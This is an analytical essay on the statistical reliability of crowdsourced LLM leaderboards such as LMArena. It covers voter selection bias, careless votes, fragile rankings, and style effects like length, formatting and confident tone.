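Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, tested what happens when researchers choose the voters. For their project, HUMAINE, they recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain to compare 28 models, and paid them £9 an hour for a task that typically took about 15 minutes. They aimed to fill 22 groups of similar size, defined by age, ethnicity and political allegiance within each country.

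As on Arena, people chose their own topic and saw answers from two unnamed models side by side. Unlike on Arena, they had to exchange at least three messages with the models before voting, and the typical conversation had six turns. A language model checked for one-word replies, pasted repetition and other signs of low effort, and warned participants when it found them. The project removed anyone with three warnings, which affected less than 1.6% of the sample.

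Participants then judged the two models on reasoning, communication style, the flow of the conversation and trustworthiness, and picked an overall winner. Petrova and colleagues weighted the results to match census data, a method called post-stratification.

The conversations looked quite different from Arena's. People sought information in 71.5% of them, personal advice in 10.5%, and technical assistance in only 2.4%. Health was the most common subject, at 12.9%. Part of the gap may come from how the two projects classified conversations. But both let people ask anything they liked, so the gap also seems to come from who took part and why.

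Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, and the researchers estimated a 95.6% probability that it was the best of the 28 models. The groups agreed less about the other models. To measure this, Petrova and colleagues averaged the differences between each model's rank within a group and its overall rank.

| Voters divided by | Average change in a model's rank |
|---|---|
| Age | 2.8 places |
| Political allegiance | 1.5 places |
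| Ethnicity | 1.3 places |

Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people aged 55 and over, it ranked fifth in the United States and tenth in Britain. Older people also had more trouble choosing, with ties rising from 9.7% of comparisons in the youngest group to 12.5% in the oldest.

If Arena's voters are mostly young, as many people assume, its ranking would place models like Magistral too high. This inference combines a guess about voters' ages with a result from another site.

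### How much of this is noise

An average of rank changes can mislead because it counts moves both up and down as positive. Even if all groups had identical tastes, small samples would shuffle the models a little and push the average above zero. Petrova and colleagues give no margin of error for the three averages, but their group sizes allow a rough check.

Each of the 22 groups supplied between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons. If these were spread evenly over the 28 models, each model would appear about 160 times per group. The 95% interval on a win rate near one half would then be about ±8 percentage points, or ±55 points on Arena's scale. Many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable even in the full data, so errors this large could easily move them by a couple of places. The method reduces this problem by pulling each group's estimates towards the overall result, but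 doesn't eliminate it.

The groups were of similar size, so noise should affect the averages for age, politics and ethnicity to a similar degree. If so, noise probably accounts for no more than about 1.3 places, the smallest of the three averages. That would mean age has a real effect, while the political and ethnic differences could be mostly chance. This reasoning is only approximate, because the method shrinks the estimates by different amounts for age, politics and ethnicity.

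Magistral's results are a reason to be cautious about drawing conclusions from a single model's rank. Its rank differs by five places between older Americans and older Britons, but by only four between young and old Americans. Either nationality matters as well as age, or the ranks of individual models are unreliable.

The evidence for the rise in ties is stronger. With about 4,400 comparisons in each age group across the two countries, the difference between 9.7% and 12.5% is roughly four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

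Prolific, which employs all three researchers, recruits paid participants for other people's studies, so it benefits from the conclusion that rankings need carefully chosen participants. Others can check the results because Petrova and colleagues have released their data. Their participants were also self-selected, in that they had signed up to do paid online studies. Weighting by age, ethnicity and politics cannot correct for that, or for any difference in how much people care about AI.

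### Do language groups disagree?

Khalaf and colleagues argue for replacing the single ranking with a mix of models that serves every group tolerably well. To look for differences between groups, they divided Arena's votes by prompt language and estimated how often two groups would prefer opposite models. This "reversal rate" was 42% to 47% for the five pairs of models with the most disagreement. For example, voters who wrote in English preferred Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 to Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, while those who wrote in Chinese, Polish or Russian preferred Gemini.

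Those numbers come from tiny samples. The Claude–Gemini result rests on 54 English votes, 17 Polish, 10 Russian and 5 Chinese. In each of the five pairs, no language other than English had more than 30 votes.

The rate also doesn't measure how strongly the groups disagree. Of the votes on Claude and Gemini, 63% were in English and 37% were in languages whose voters favored the other model. The published figure of 47% is the chance that two randomly drawn votes come from opposite groups, or 2 × 0.63 × 0.37. It would be the same if English voters had preferred Claude by a single vote.

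Chance alone would produce several such cases. Suppose two models are equally good and every language group has the same tastes, so that each group's majority is a coin toss. The English majority will then differ from all three others one time in eight. The 23 models form 253 possible pairs, and if only 32 of those were evenly matched, about four would show this pattern by chance. Four of the five published pairs show it. The true differences between languages may still be large, but these five pairs are weak evidence for them.

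Even a real difference in rankings between languages might reflect how well the models write each language rather than voters' tastes. A model that writes clumsy Polish should lose votes in Polish, and an English speaker who could read the answers might vote the same way. The difference would still matter to Polish users, who need a ranking for their own language.

Jung and colleagues' data on political prompts reveal little about the make-up of Arena's voters. They identified 1,158 prompts about political or historical disputes and checked whether each answer presented several viewpoints or took a side. Only 81 decisive battles matched one kind of answer against the other. The answer that took a side won 54% of them (95% interval 44% to 65%), so the data cannot show which kind voters preferred. Even a clear preference would have been hard to interpret, because nobody knows the voters' politics.

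Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues published an earlier dataset, PRISM, in 2024. It combines the backgrounds and values of 1,500 people born in 75 countries with their reactions to 21 language models in live conversations. PRISM covers many more countries than HUMAINE, but has far fewer participants spread across them. It shows that researchers can collect opinions on chatbots along with the personal details that Arena's data lack.

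### Why more votes do not cure selection

More votes make LMArena's scores more precise, but they make its ranking more representative only if they come from people whose views were missing. The site used to tell visitors, without that condition, that "the more you vote, the more reliable and representative the leaderboard becomes".

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng published an exact formula for the error that remains in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data* (2018). Suppose each person in a population prefers model A or model B, and some of them vote once. The difference between the voters' average opinion and the whole population's is

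error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here *f* is the share of the population that votes, σ is the standard deviation of opinion (0.5 when the population is evenly split), and ρ is the correlation between voting and opinion. The correlation is zero if supporters of both models are equally likely to vote, and positive if A's supporters are more likely to.

The formula follows from the definition of a correlation. Each person's voting number is 1 if they vote and 0 if they don't. The voters' average opinion differs from the population's by the covariance between voting number and opinion, divided by *f*. That covariance is the correlation times the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of the voting number is √(*f*(1 − *f*)). Dividing this by *f* gives the square root in the formula.

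An invented example shows how large the error can be. A billion people use chatbots, and half prefer model A while half prefer model B. Ten million of them vote once each, so *f* is 1%. The correlation is only 0.005, so 1.05% of A's supporters vote, compared with 0.95% of B's. The error is 0.005 × √99 × 0.5, or about 2.5 percentage points. Model A gets 52.5% of the votes and a lead of 17 points on Arena's scale, when the two models should be tied.

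The ten million votes are about as accurate as a typical random sample of 400 votes. The usual 95% interval for ten million votes is ±0.03 percentage points, so the error is about 80 times as large as the published uncertainty.

Recruiting another ten million voters would help a little. If the correlation stayed at 0.005, the votes would be as informative as a random sample of about 800. Extra votes from the same people would not help, because *f* depends on the number of voters, not the number of votes.

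A correlation of 0.005 is small, but Meng estimated one of about that size for Donald Trump's supporters in surveys before the 2016 American election. They were slightly less likely to take part or to say whom they supported. Nobody has estimated the correlation for Arena, which would require knowing what people who don't vote there think of the same answers. It could also differ from one pair of models to the next, and Arena's visitors vote different numbers of times on different questions, so the example only illustrates how selection could affect Arena's results.

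### A ranking for enthusiasts

If the ranking is meant to describe only the voters, *f* is 100% and the formula gives an error of zero. A ranking of enthusiasts' preferences is legitimate if it is labeled as one.

Caoui argues for listening to Arena's voters because they are probably heavy chatbot users who account for a meaningful share of real consumer use, and because AI companies pay attention to what they think. They may also notice small differences in quality that other people would miss. A software company choosing a model for its programmers might reasonably trust such voters more than a cross-section of the public.

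But LMArena has not limited its claims to enthusiasts. A ranking that represented only their preferences should also count each person once, although LMArena would need a better way to tell people apart than by network address.

Someone who wants a ranking for a different population can use the released data to correct part of the problem. When Caoui estimated how much ordinary users gain from better models, he reweighted the topics to match what people ask ChatGPT. This brings the mix of questions closer to what ordinary users ask, but Arena's voters still judge the answers, and reweighting the voters would require knowing who they are.

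## Careless votes, honest disagreement and close rankings

A perfectly representative crowd would still produce a poor ranking if its members voted without reading the answers. The simplest kind of careless vote is a random one. Random votes favour no model, since each model gets about half of them, but they make good and bad models look more alike.

### What random votes do to a score

Suppose that model A wins a share *p* of careful votes against model B, and that a share *r* of all votes is random. A wins its usual share of the careful votes and half of the random ones, so

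recorded win rate = (1 − *r*)*p* + *r*/2

If A should lead by 100 points, careful voters choose it 64.0% of the time. If 10% of votes are random, its recorded win rate falls to 62.6%, which corresponds to a lead of about 90 points. Random votes shrink large leads more than small ones.

| True lead in points | Lead with 10% random votes | Lead with 30% random votes |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 6 | 5 |
| 34 | 31 | 24 |
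| 100 | 90 | 69 |
| 400 | 327 | 226 |

On average, random votes leave two models in the same order, because a win rate above one half stays above one half. The same holds for a whole list of models if random votes are equally common in every pairing and every pairing carries equal weight. Arena's weighting is meant to meet the second condition.

Random votes also make it harder to separate two close models. With 10% random votes, the gap in win rates shrinks by a tenth while the chance variation stays about the same, so Arena needs about 1.23 times as many votes (1/0.9²) to detect it. With 30% random votes, it needs about twice as many. Extra votes make up for the lost precision, but they don't restore the gap to its true size. The confidence interval doesn't show the shrinkage either, because it is calculated around the shrunken score.

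For close models, too few votes are usually a bigger problem than careless ones. Suppose two models are 7 points apart and are compared 1,000 times. Chance puts the weaker one ahead 26% of the time if every voter is careful, and 28% of the time if a tenth of the votes are random. With 10,000 comparisons, the figures fall to 2.2% and 3.5%.

### When some answers go unread

Carelessness can reverse the order of two models if it is more common on some questions than on others. A long program takes more effort to judge than a film recommendation, so voters are probably more tempted to vote on it carelessly.

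Suppose half of all battles involve hard questions, on which careful voters prefer model A 60% of the time. The other half involve easy questions, on which they prefer model B 56% of the time. If every vote is careful, A wins 52% of battles overall and leads by 14 rating points. Now suppose half of the votes on hard questions are random, while careful voters' preferences stay the same. A's win rate on hard questions falls to 55%, its overall rate falls to 49.5%, and B takes the lead by about 3 points.

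Random votes can also affect a single model if people tend not to read its answers. They pull its win rate towards 50%, which hurts a model that is stronger than its opponents and helps a weaker one. A weak model could therefore gain by writing answers so long that voters don't finish them.

These examples use invented numbers. Nobody appears to have published how often Arena's voters leave answers unread, or whether this depends on length and difficulty.

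### A simulation with real votes

Zhao and colleagues simulated random voting using 57,477 votes that Arena had released, covering 64 models. They treated the ranking from those votes as correct, gave random labels to 1%, 5% or 10% of the votes, and ranked the models again. They tracked three arbitrarily chosen models.

| Model | Original rank | 1% random | 5% random | 10% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
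| Llama-2-7b-chat | 21 | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 39 | 39 | 41 | 34 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.2 | 36 | 38 | 38 | 41 |

With random labels on 10% of the votes, two of the three models had moved five places, though perhaps only 100 votes per model had really changed. The random labels were spread across the whole dataset, and the three models together appeared in fewer than 10% of its votes. Each model therefore had roughly 1,900 votes at most, of which about 190 got random labels, and a random label often matches the old one.

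By a rough calculation, a change of that size would usually move a model's score by no more than 7 points. The original score of a model with 1,900 votes already had a margin of error of about ±16 points. Models in the middle of the list had such similar scores that a small change in score moved them many places. Removing a single vote from the same data swapped the models in 20th and 21st place (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025, *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*).

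The directions of the moves also suggest chance. One model rose five places and the other fell five, and the one that rose had first dropped two places when 5% of the votes were random. Zhao and colleagues report a single rank for each share of random votes and don't report how the ranks varied over repeated runs, so a second run might have moved different models.

Arena's current text ranking has 9.2 million votes on 427 models, or about 43,000 per model, compared with 1,800 in the simulation. Random relabelling would therefore shift each score about a fifth as much. However, the simulation may understate the total effect of carelessness, because Zhao and colleagues randomly relabelled votes in data that presumably already contained some careless ones.

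### Why disagreement does not expose careless voters

Careful voters sometimes disagree, so removing people whose votes differ from everyone else's could remove careful voters along with careless ones. Zhao and colleagues call a vote arbitrary when the voter makes an honest effort but neither answer is clearly better.

To see how much careful people agree, the researchers recruited four computer science undergraduates who were enthusiastic about language research. The students had unlimited time and could ask for clarification. They judged answers to open questions such as "How can the education system be improved?" and rated the thesis, organisation, reasoning, perspectives and writing style separately. The answers came from four pairs of models, including GPT-3.5 against the much stronger GPT-4o.

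Zhao and colleagues measured agreement with a statistic called Fleiss' kappa, which allows for the fact that people sometimes agree by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. For example, if two people agree on 55% of items when chance would give 50%, kappa is 0.10. The students' 20 kappas, one for each quality in each pairing, ranged from −0.12 to 0.27. Fifteen were below 0.10, and five of those were negative.

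The study was small and used deliberately subjective questions. Kappa can also be low when nearly everybody prefers the same model, because chance agreement is then high. The result therefore can't show what share of Arena's votes are arbitrary, but it does show that people who are trying hard can still disagree often.

Arbitrary and random votes affect the scores in the same way. If sincere voters split evenly on a tenth of all battles, A's recorded win rate is again 0.9*p* + 0.05, where *p* is its win rate in the rest. The smaller lead is then correct, because voters as a group have no preference between the models on those questions. Zhao and colleagues therefore argue that arbitrary votes are useful evidence and shouldn't be discarded. If the same tenth came from people who hadn't read the answers, the smaller lead would be wrong.

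Careless voters stand out only on questions where careful voters mostly agree, and only after many votes. In battles between models 100 points apart, careful voters choose the stronger model 64% of the time, while random clickers choose it 50% of the time. A test would need about 75 such votes from each person to catch 80% of random clickers while wrongly flagging 5% of careful voters. The average Arena user in the founding paper had cast fewer than three votes.

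Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *am-ELO*, ran into this shortage when they tried to estimate each voter's reliability along with the models' scores. Their method multiplies the difference between two models' strengths by a number for the voter:

P(voter *k* prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θₖ(*a* − *b*)))

A voter with θ near zero is clicking at random, one with a high θ nearly always prefers the stronger model, and one with a negative θ tends to prefer the weaker model. Liu and colleagues started with 33,000 Arena votes from 13,000 internet addresses, but kept only voters who had cast at least 50. That left 42 people, 0.3% of the addresses, who had cast 13% of the votes.

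When Liu and colleagues altered some of these voters' choices to imitate bad voting, their method identified those voters with about 90% accuracy. But their "random" voters never kept the original choice. Each win became a tie or a win for the other model, with equal probability. If two models are 100 rating points apart and a tie counts as half, such a voter would give the stronger model only 43% of the points, which makes the voter easier to spot than someone tossing a coin. Even a perfect version of the method would give a low θ to a careful person with unusual tastes, because it measures agreement with the overall ranking.

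The founding paper's test for anomalous users has similar limits. It compares a person's votes with earlier votes on the same pairs of models. Chiang and colleagues tried it on 25 users chosen for their repetitive or meaningless prompts, such as typing "hi" 100 times, and 25 ordinary users with at least 50 votes each. At the stricter of two settings, it caught 13 of the 25 suspicious users and wrongly flagged one ordinary user. People who type sensible questions and then vote without reading the answers are presumably harder to catch.

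### How few votes decide first place

Huang and colleagues asked how few votes they would have to remove to change which model ranked first. Testing every combination of votes would take far too long, so they estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two models, removed the most influential ones, and fitted the scores again to check that the order had changed.

Removing two of the 57,477 Arena votes was enough to change which model ranked first. Both votes were losses by the second-placed version of GPT-4 to much weaker models, and without them it overtook the version of GPT-4 in first place. One voter had asked how to make an installable Python package, and the other wanted ideas for C++ projects to put on a CV. Huang and colleagues showed the answers to a later model, GPT-5.1, which rated the losing answer clearly better both times. The voters may have been careless, or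 they may have wanted something that GPT-5.1's assessment didn't account for.

Upsets like these have extra influence because each vote moves a score in proportion to how surprising it is. A model that loses when it had a 91% chance of winning scores 0.91 below expectation, compared with 0.5 for a loss to an equal opponent. But removing two upsets would raise a model with a couple of thousand votes by only about a point, so the two versions of GPT-4 must have been almost tied already.

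Huang and colleagues repeated the test on other Arena rankings, on sports results, and on MT-bench, a set of 80 questions written to distinguish chatbots by skills such as reasoning and maths.

| Comparisons | Judges | Removed to change first place | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, text | Visitors | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | None | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Arena, text | AI model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
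| Arena, images | Visitors | 28 of 29,845 | 0.094% |
| Arena, web development | Visitors | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Arena, web search | Visitors | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | AI model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| Men's tennis | None | 6 of 278 | 2.16% |
| MT-bench | Experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench's ranking was more robust because of its carefully designed questions and its expert judges, 58 people who were mostly graduate students. The table supports the questions as an explanation more than the judges, because MT-bench was still fairly robust and Arena's text ranking was still fragile when an AI model did the judging.

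The number of competitors and the gaps between them probably matter too. MT-bench compared only six models, while Arena's text data covered 64, including two nearly identical versions of GPT-4 at the top. When Huang and colleagues excluded the second-placed model, they then had to remove 38 votes to change the leader, and 63 when they excluded the models in second to fifth place. In basketball, where careless voters can't affect the results, 17 of almost 110,000 games still determined which team ranked first.

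These counts describe the worst case, in which somebody picks the votes that matter most. When Huang and colleagues instead removed a random 1% of Arena's text votes, or about 575, the leader stayed in place in 77 of 100 trials. In every other dataset, the leader stayed in place in all 100. Careless voters don't coordinate their mistakes, so the random trials are a better guide to the harm those mistakes do.

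Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, extended the test to adding votes and reversing them. On the same Arena text data, they changed the leader by removing five votes, reversing three or adding nine. Reversing 30 votes chosen to disrupt the ranking as much as possible changed the order of about 15 of the 2,016 possible pairs of models, while reversing 30 random votes barely affected the ranking.

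Their counts don't always match the earlier ones. Both studies had to remove 92 expert votes to change MT-bench's leader, but for web development Oyarhoseini and colleagues had to remove 179, while Huang and colleagues had to remove only 18. Both used shortcuts that can miss a smaller set of votes, so each count is enough to change the leader but may not be the minimum.

Taking the margin of error into account makes a ranking more stable. Oyarhoseini and colleagues also counted the changes needed to lift a model's whole confidence interval above that of the model one place ahead, and found that this took 13 times as many on average. For the models in 22nd and 23rd place in Arena's text data, the number of reversed votes needed rose from one to 12. Readers who treat models with overlapping intervals as tied are therefore less likely to be misled by a few odd votes, although 12 votes out of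 57,477 is still very few.

### How often experts agree with Arena's voters

A stable ranking can still reward wrong answers. To check the quality of Arena's votes, Chiang and colleagues randomly selected 160 battles in which GPT-4-Turbo faced either Llama-2-13B or GPT-3.5-Turbo. They gave the questions and answers, without the models' names, to Berkeley graduate students whom they treated as experts. The students checked facts with search engines and spent three to five minutes on each battle.

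Voters agreed with the experts 73% to 83% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 79% to 90% of the time. Chiang and colleagues attributed most of the gap to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors, and most of the disagreement between experts to questions with no single right answer. They concluded that the votes were of decent quality.

The agreement percentages are less impressive than they look because GPT-4-Turbo won most of the battles. Two people who each chose it 85% of the time without reading the answers would agree on about 75% of battles. The next table estimates chance agreement from the published win rates, assuming that every vote picked a winner.

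| Opponent of GPT-4-Turbo | People compared | Agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | Voters and expert 1 | 72.8% | 74.6% | −0.07 |
| Llama-2-13B | Voters and expert 2 | 77.8% | 73.0% | 0.18 |
| Llama-2-13B | Expert 1 and expert 2 | 89.8% | 79.1% | 0.51 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Voters and expert 1 | 73.8% | 67.1% | 0.20 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Voters and expert 2 | 83.1% | 70.7% | 0.42 |
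| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Expert 1 and expert 2 | 79.4% | 75.6% | 0.16 |

In battles with Llama, voters agreed with the first expert slightly less often than chance would predict. But in battles with GPT-3.5, voters agreed with the second expert more than the first expert did. With so few battles, each kappa could easily be off by 0.2 or more, so the study is weak evidence about whether voters judge individual answers well.

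Voters and experts both favoured GPT-4-Turbo overall. Voters chose it over Llama 81% of the time, and the two experts did so 89% and 87% of the time. Voters chose it over GPT-3.5 76% of the time, compared with 83% and 89% for the experts. The voters' preference was weaker in both comparisons, as the formula for random votes predicts. If the experts were right and random voting explained the whole difference, between 15% and 33% of the votes would have been random. This range is only illustrative, because the sample is small and the voters may also have had different tastes or made honest mistakes.

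Both contests were also easy to judge by current standards. GPT-4-Turbo led Llama by about 250 points among these voters, while 34 points separated the top 15 models in November 2026. Voters and experts would probably agree less often about models that close.

Surge AI reached a much harsher conclusion after it reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one, the voter preferred an answer that put a line from *The Wizard of Oz* in the wrong scene. In another, the voter preferred an answer that claimed a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, although the round pan covers about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117.

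Surge AI doesn't explain how it chose the 500 votes, who reviewed them, or whether the reviewers knew which answer had won, so its 52% disagreement rate is hard to interpret. If voters had tossed coins, a reviewer who always picked a winner would have disagreed with about 50% of them. Taken at face value, the 52% would make Arena's votes no better than coin tosses, yet the voters in Chiang and colleagues' sample chose GPT-4-Turbo over Llama four times out of five. The figure would be more plausible if Surge AI had picked close contests, or had counted a disagreement whenever a voter chose a winner and the reviewer saw a tie.

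Surge AI also says that voters skim for two seconds before clicking, but gives no timing data. It sells human labelling to AI developers, so it benefits if they distrust unpaid votes. Arena's founders stood to benefit from finding the votes on their platform reliable, but they described how they checked them and published the agreement rates.

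## Length, formatting and tone

Careless votes can follow a pattern. Someone who hasn't read two answers can still tell which is longer, which has headings and bullet points, and which sounds friendlier. If hurried voters choose on that basis, their votes will favor the same kinds of answers.

Voters who pick the longer answer distort rankings far more than voters who choose at random. Suppose two models are equally good, but one always writes longer answers. If 10% of voters pick the longer answer, the wordier model wins 55% of battles and leads by 35 points, about the gap between first and fifteenth place in November 2026. The models would stay level if those voters chose at random.

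### What a hurried voter can see

A voter needs knowledge and several minutes to check whether an explanation of tenancy law is right, but only about a second to notice headings, lists, bold text and emoji. An answer's confidence or warmth usually shows in its first line. These cues have some value, because a long and well-organised answer may well cover more of the question, but a voter who relies on them too much faces no penalty.

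Voters with little time or interest probably rely on length, formatting and tone more than careful voters do. For Arena, this is an inference, because its published analyses estimate how much style affects voters as a whole and don't separate these two groups.

The best evidence for the inference comes from older research on persuasion. In 1984 the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo gave students three or nine arguments, either all strong or all weak, for a new compulsory exam. Students who didn't expect the exam to affect them found nine arguments more persuasive than three, even when the arguments were weak. Students who expected to sit the exam paid more attention to the quality of the arguments. Arena voters with a real problem to solve may resemble the students who expected to sit the exam, while voters who are passing the time may resemble the others.

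### How style control works

By August 2024, Arena's users were asking why GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, ranked so high and Claude so low. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) attributed these rankings partly to response length and formatting, and introduced style control to correct for them.

LMSYS measured four features of each answer: its length in tokens (words or pieces of words) and its numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. For each feature, it compared the two answers in a battle:

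z = (A's count − B's count) / (A's count + B's count)

Dividing the difference in length by the combined length makes it proportional. Answers of 40 and 20 tokens give a z of 0.33, while the same 20-token gap between answers of 520 and 500 tokens gives only 0.02. LMSYS then rescaled each feature so that a typical difference, one standard deviation, equals 1.

The four differences go into the Bradley–Terry formula next to the models' strengths, *a* and *b*:

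P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*a* − *b* + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)))

A computer estimates the strengths and the four style coefficients (the γs) together. It can separate them because each model writes longer answers to some questions than to others. If models tend to do better in the battles where they write more than usual, length gets a positive coefficient, and some of the credit for those wins goes to length instead of to the model.

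| Feature | Coefficient | Value of a typical difference, in points | Coefficient if length is left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 43 | – |
| Lists | 0.031 | 5 | 0.111 |
| Headings | 0.024 | 4 | 0.044 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 3 | 0.056 |

The length of an answer affects votes far more than its lists, headers or bold text. Lists look important when LMSYS leaves length out of its analysis, but mostly because long answers contain more of them.

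Suppose A writes 600 tokens, B writes 300, and they use the same formatting. The difference in length, as a share of the combined length, is 300/900, or 0.33. If that is a typical difference, it counts as 1 after rescaling, and length adds 0.249 to the exponent. If the two models were equally strong, A would then win 56% of such battles. If A wins 60% of them, its uncorrected lead is 70 points. Style control attributes 43 of those points to length, which leaves A 27 points ahead.

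Style control can also overcorrect. In the earlier example, the wordier of two equally good models led by 35 points. If its answers were longer by the typical amount, style control would subtract 43 points and put it 8 points behind. The length coefficient is an average over many voters, models and questions, so it is too large for some pairs and too small for others.

### Which models rose and fell

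Before the correction, five models were tied for sixth place in the overall ranking. Afterwards they ranged from fourth to eighteenth.

| Model | Original rank | Controlling for length | Controlling for formatting | Controlling for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (experimental) | 6 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
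| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Claude 3 Opus gained much more from the control for formatting than from the control for length, presumably because it used little formatting. Llama 3.1 405B's overall rank didn't change, although LMSYS wrote that the model rose substantially. On hard prompts, Llama climbed from fourth to third, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved from second to a tie for first.

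Many of these models had close scores, so whether a model rose or fell is more informative than how many places it moved, even for the one that fell twelve. Two small models fell below most of the leading large ones, which suggests that the small models' answers looked better than they were, or at least that voters liked them for their presentation.

### What the default ranking shows today

Arena publishes rankings with and without style control for text, vision (questions about images), web search and documents. Its rankings for code and for generated images and videos have only one version. In August 2025 Arena made the ranking without style control the default for search, because it had noticed that style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat. Arena presented this as a change for search alone, which implies that the text ranking shows style-controlled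 scores by default.

If so, the leading text models' small margins in November 2026 already reflect the correction. Deducting points from a model because it writes long answers would correct for length twice.

### Friendly answers

*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) extended the method to emoji and tone. The researchers used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to label the chatbot's tone in each conversation on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive.

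Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. A 64% win rate corresponds to a rating lead of about 98 points. These are raw win rates, so some or all of that lead may be due to very positive answers being longer or coming from stronger models.

Chen and colleagues put tone into the regression with length, formatting and the models' strengths, and found that it had a much smaller effect than length. The coefficient for length was 0.238, compared with 0.029 for a very positive tone, −0.026 for neutral and −0.043 for negative. The coefficient for emoji was close to zero (−0.004), so emoji themselves don't seem to win votes, though voters may like the kind of answer that contains them.

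The extra controls moved Grok-3 down, along with an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had tuned for chat. Claude 3.7, whose answers were plainer, moved up.

Very negative answers did surprisingly well, beating neutral ones 54% of the time. Chen and colleagues suggest that some visitors asked for rudeness, with prompts such as "Roast me". The tone labels may also be part of the explanation, since many readers would call LMArena's example of a very negative answer blunt and correct. It calmly explains that nobody has ever moved Egypt across the Golden Gate Bridge and calls the question nonsense.

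LMArena's example of a merely negative answer has a different problem, which is that the answer is wrong. Asked how many sisters Sally has if each of her three brothers has two sisters, the chatbot corrects the user's wording and then answers seven, when the right number is one. A voter who rejected that answer may have objected more to the error than to the tone, but a regression that includes tone and leaves out correctness can attribute the vote only to tone.

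People like different styles. Petrova and colleagues recruited a balanced, paid sample for HUMAINE, where Grok-3 ranked lower than on Arena. It came second for reasoning and task performance but eighth for communication style, which suggests that its style had helped it on Arena. The two projects differed in voters and conversation length, and either difference could explain the contrast.

### Confidence and missed errors

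A confident tone can please readers and make mistakes harder for them to notice. In 2024 Tom Hosking and colleagues asked people to look for errors in answers that language models had written with varying assertiveness. People tended to report fewer factual errors in answers that sounded more assertive. Petrova and colleagues cite this work as a reason not to treat people's preferences as the only standard of quality.

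The influence of a confident tone is a more serious problem than a taste for bullet points. Voters can see a list and decide whether it helps, but those who miss an error because the answer sounded confident don't know that the tone influenced them. They would presumably want to change their votes if they found out.

Wu and Aji, in *Style Over Substance*, tested more directly how raters weigh factual errors against presentation. They created machine-written answers with deliberate flaws and had crowd workers, experts and language models compare them. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Factual errors are harder for a fluent reader to notice than grammatical mistakes, because the reader has to know or check the correct fact.

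Neither experiment used Arena's voters, but Arena's own votes show a similar pattern. Caoui found that voters strongly disliked tentative answers, even after he allowed for the models' scores on standard tests. Hedging is sometimes unhelpful and sometimes the only honest response, and his data can't show how often the tentative answer was the more accurate one.

Voters may also find it easier to pick a winner than to judge whether an answer deserves trust. HUMAINE's participants called a tie on trust, ethics and safety in 65% of comparisons, but called a tie overall in only 10%. Perhaps most of the conversations gave them no reason to distrust either model. Even so, an overall vote for one model is usually weak evidence of which answer the voter found more trustworthy.

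### Citations, charts and waiting time

In arenas for chatbots that search the web, citations are another surface feature. *Search Arena* (2025), by Mihran Miroyan and colleagues, found that voters preferred answers with more citations, even when the cited pages didn't support the claims attached to them. Voters can see a row of links at a glance, but to check one they have to open it and find the relevant passage.

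Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison for data analysis in *DSArena*. Each user uploaded a dataset and a question, received reports from two unnamed models, and voted for one. The reports averaged 13 pages and about 3,200 words, so reading both in full would take nearly half an hour.

Sun and colleagues collected 2,038 votes from 779 people and estimated the effects of nine features at once, while adjusting for the strength of each model. A typical advantage in the number of figures multiplied a report's odds of winning by 1.68, equivalent to about 90 points on Arena's scale, and a typical advantage in tables multiplied them by 1.58. Extra words had no clear effect once the regression included the other features. Length may therefore win votes in a chat partly because it is the most visible sign of effort, while in a report voters can look to charts and tables instead.

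Sun and colleagues had three AI models judge 500 of the comparisons to see what happens when looks and correctness conflict. In 37 cases, the AI judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. People chose the more correct report in 15 of those cases (40.5%), while the AI judges chose it 68% to 78% of the time.

With only 37 cases, the 95% interval for people runs from about 26% to 56%, so they may have been evenly split. The comparison also favours the AI judges, because they decided which report was more correct. They had surface preferences too, favouring reports whose authors had used more software tools and produced more files.

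The sample of 500 also looks unusual. The report with more pages won 50.4% of comparisons in the full data but 68.9% in the sample. A random sample of that size should come within about five percentage points of the full-data figure. Until someone explains the gap, the regression on all 2,038 votes is better evidence than the comparison with AI judges.

Sun and colleagues suggest that people want to find the main results quickly and don't check the whole method. That fits the idea that voters save effort by relying on visible features, but Sun and colleagues did not measure reading time.

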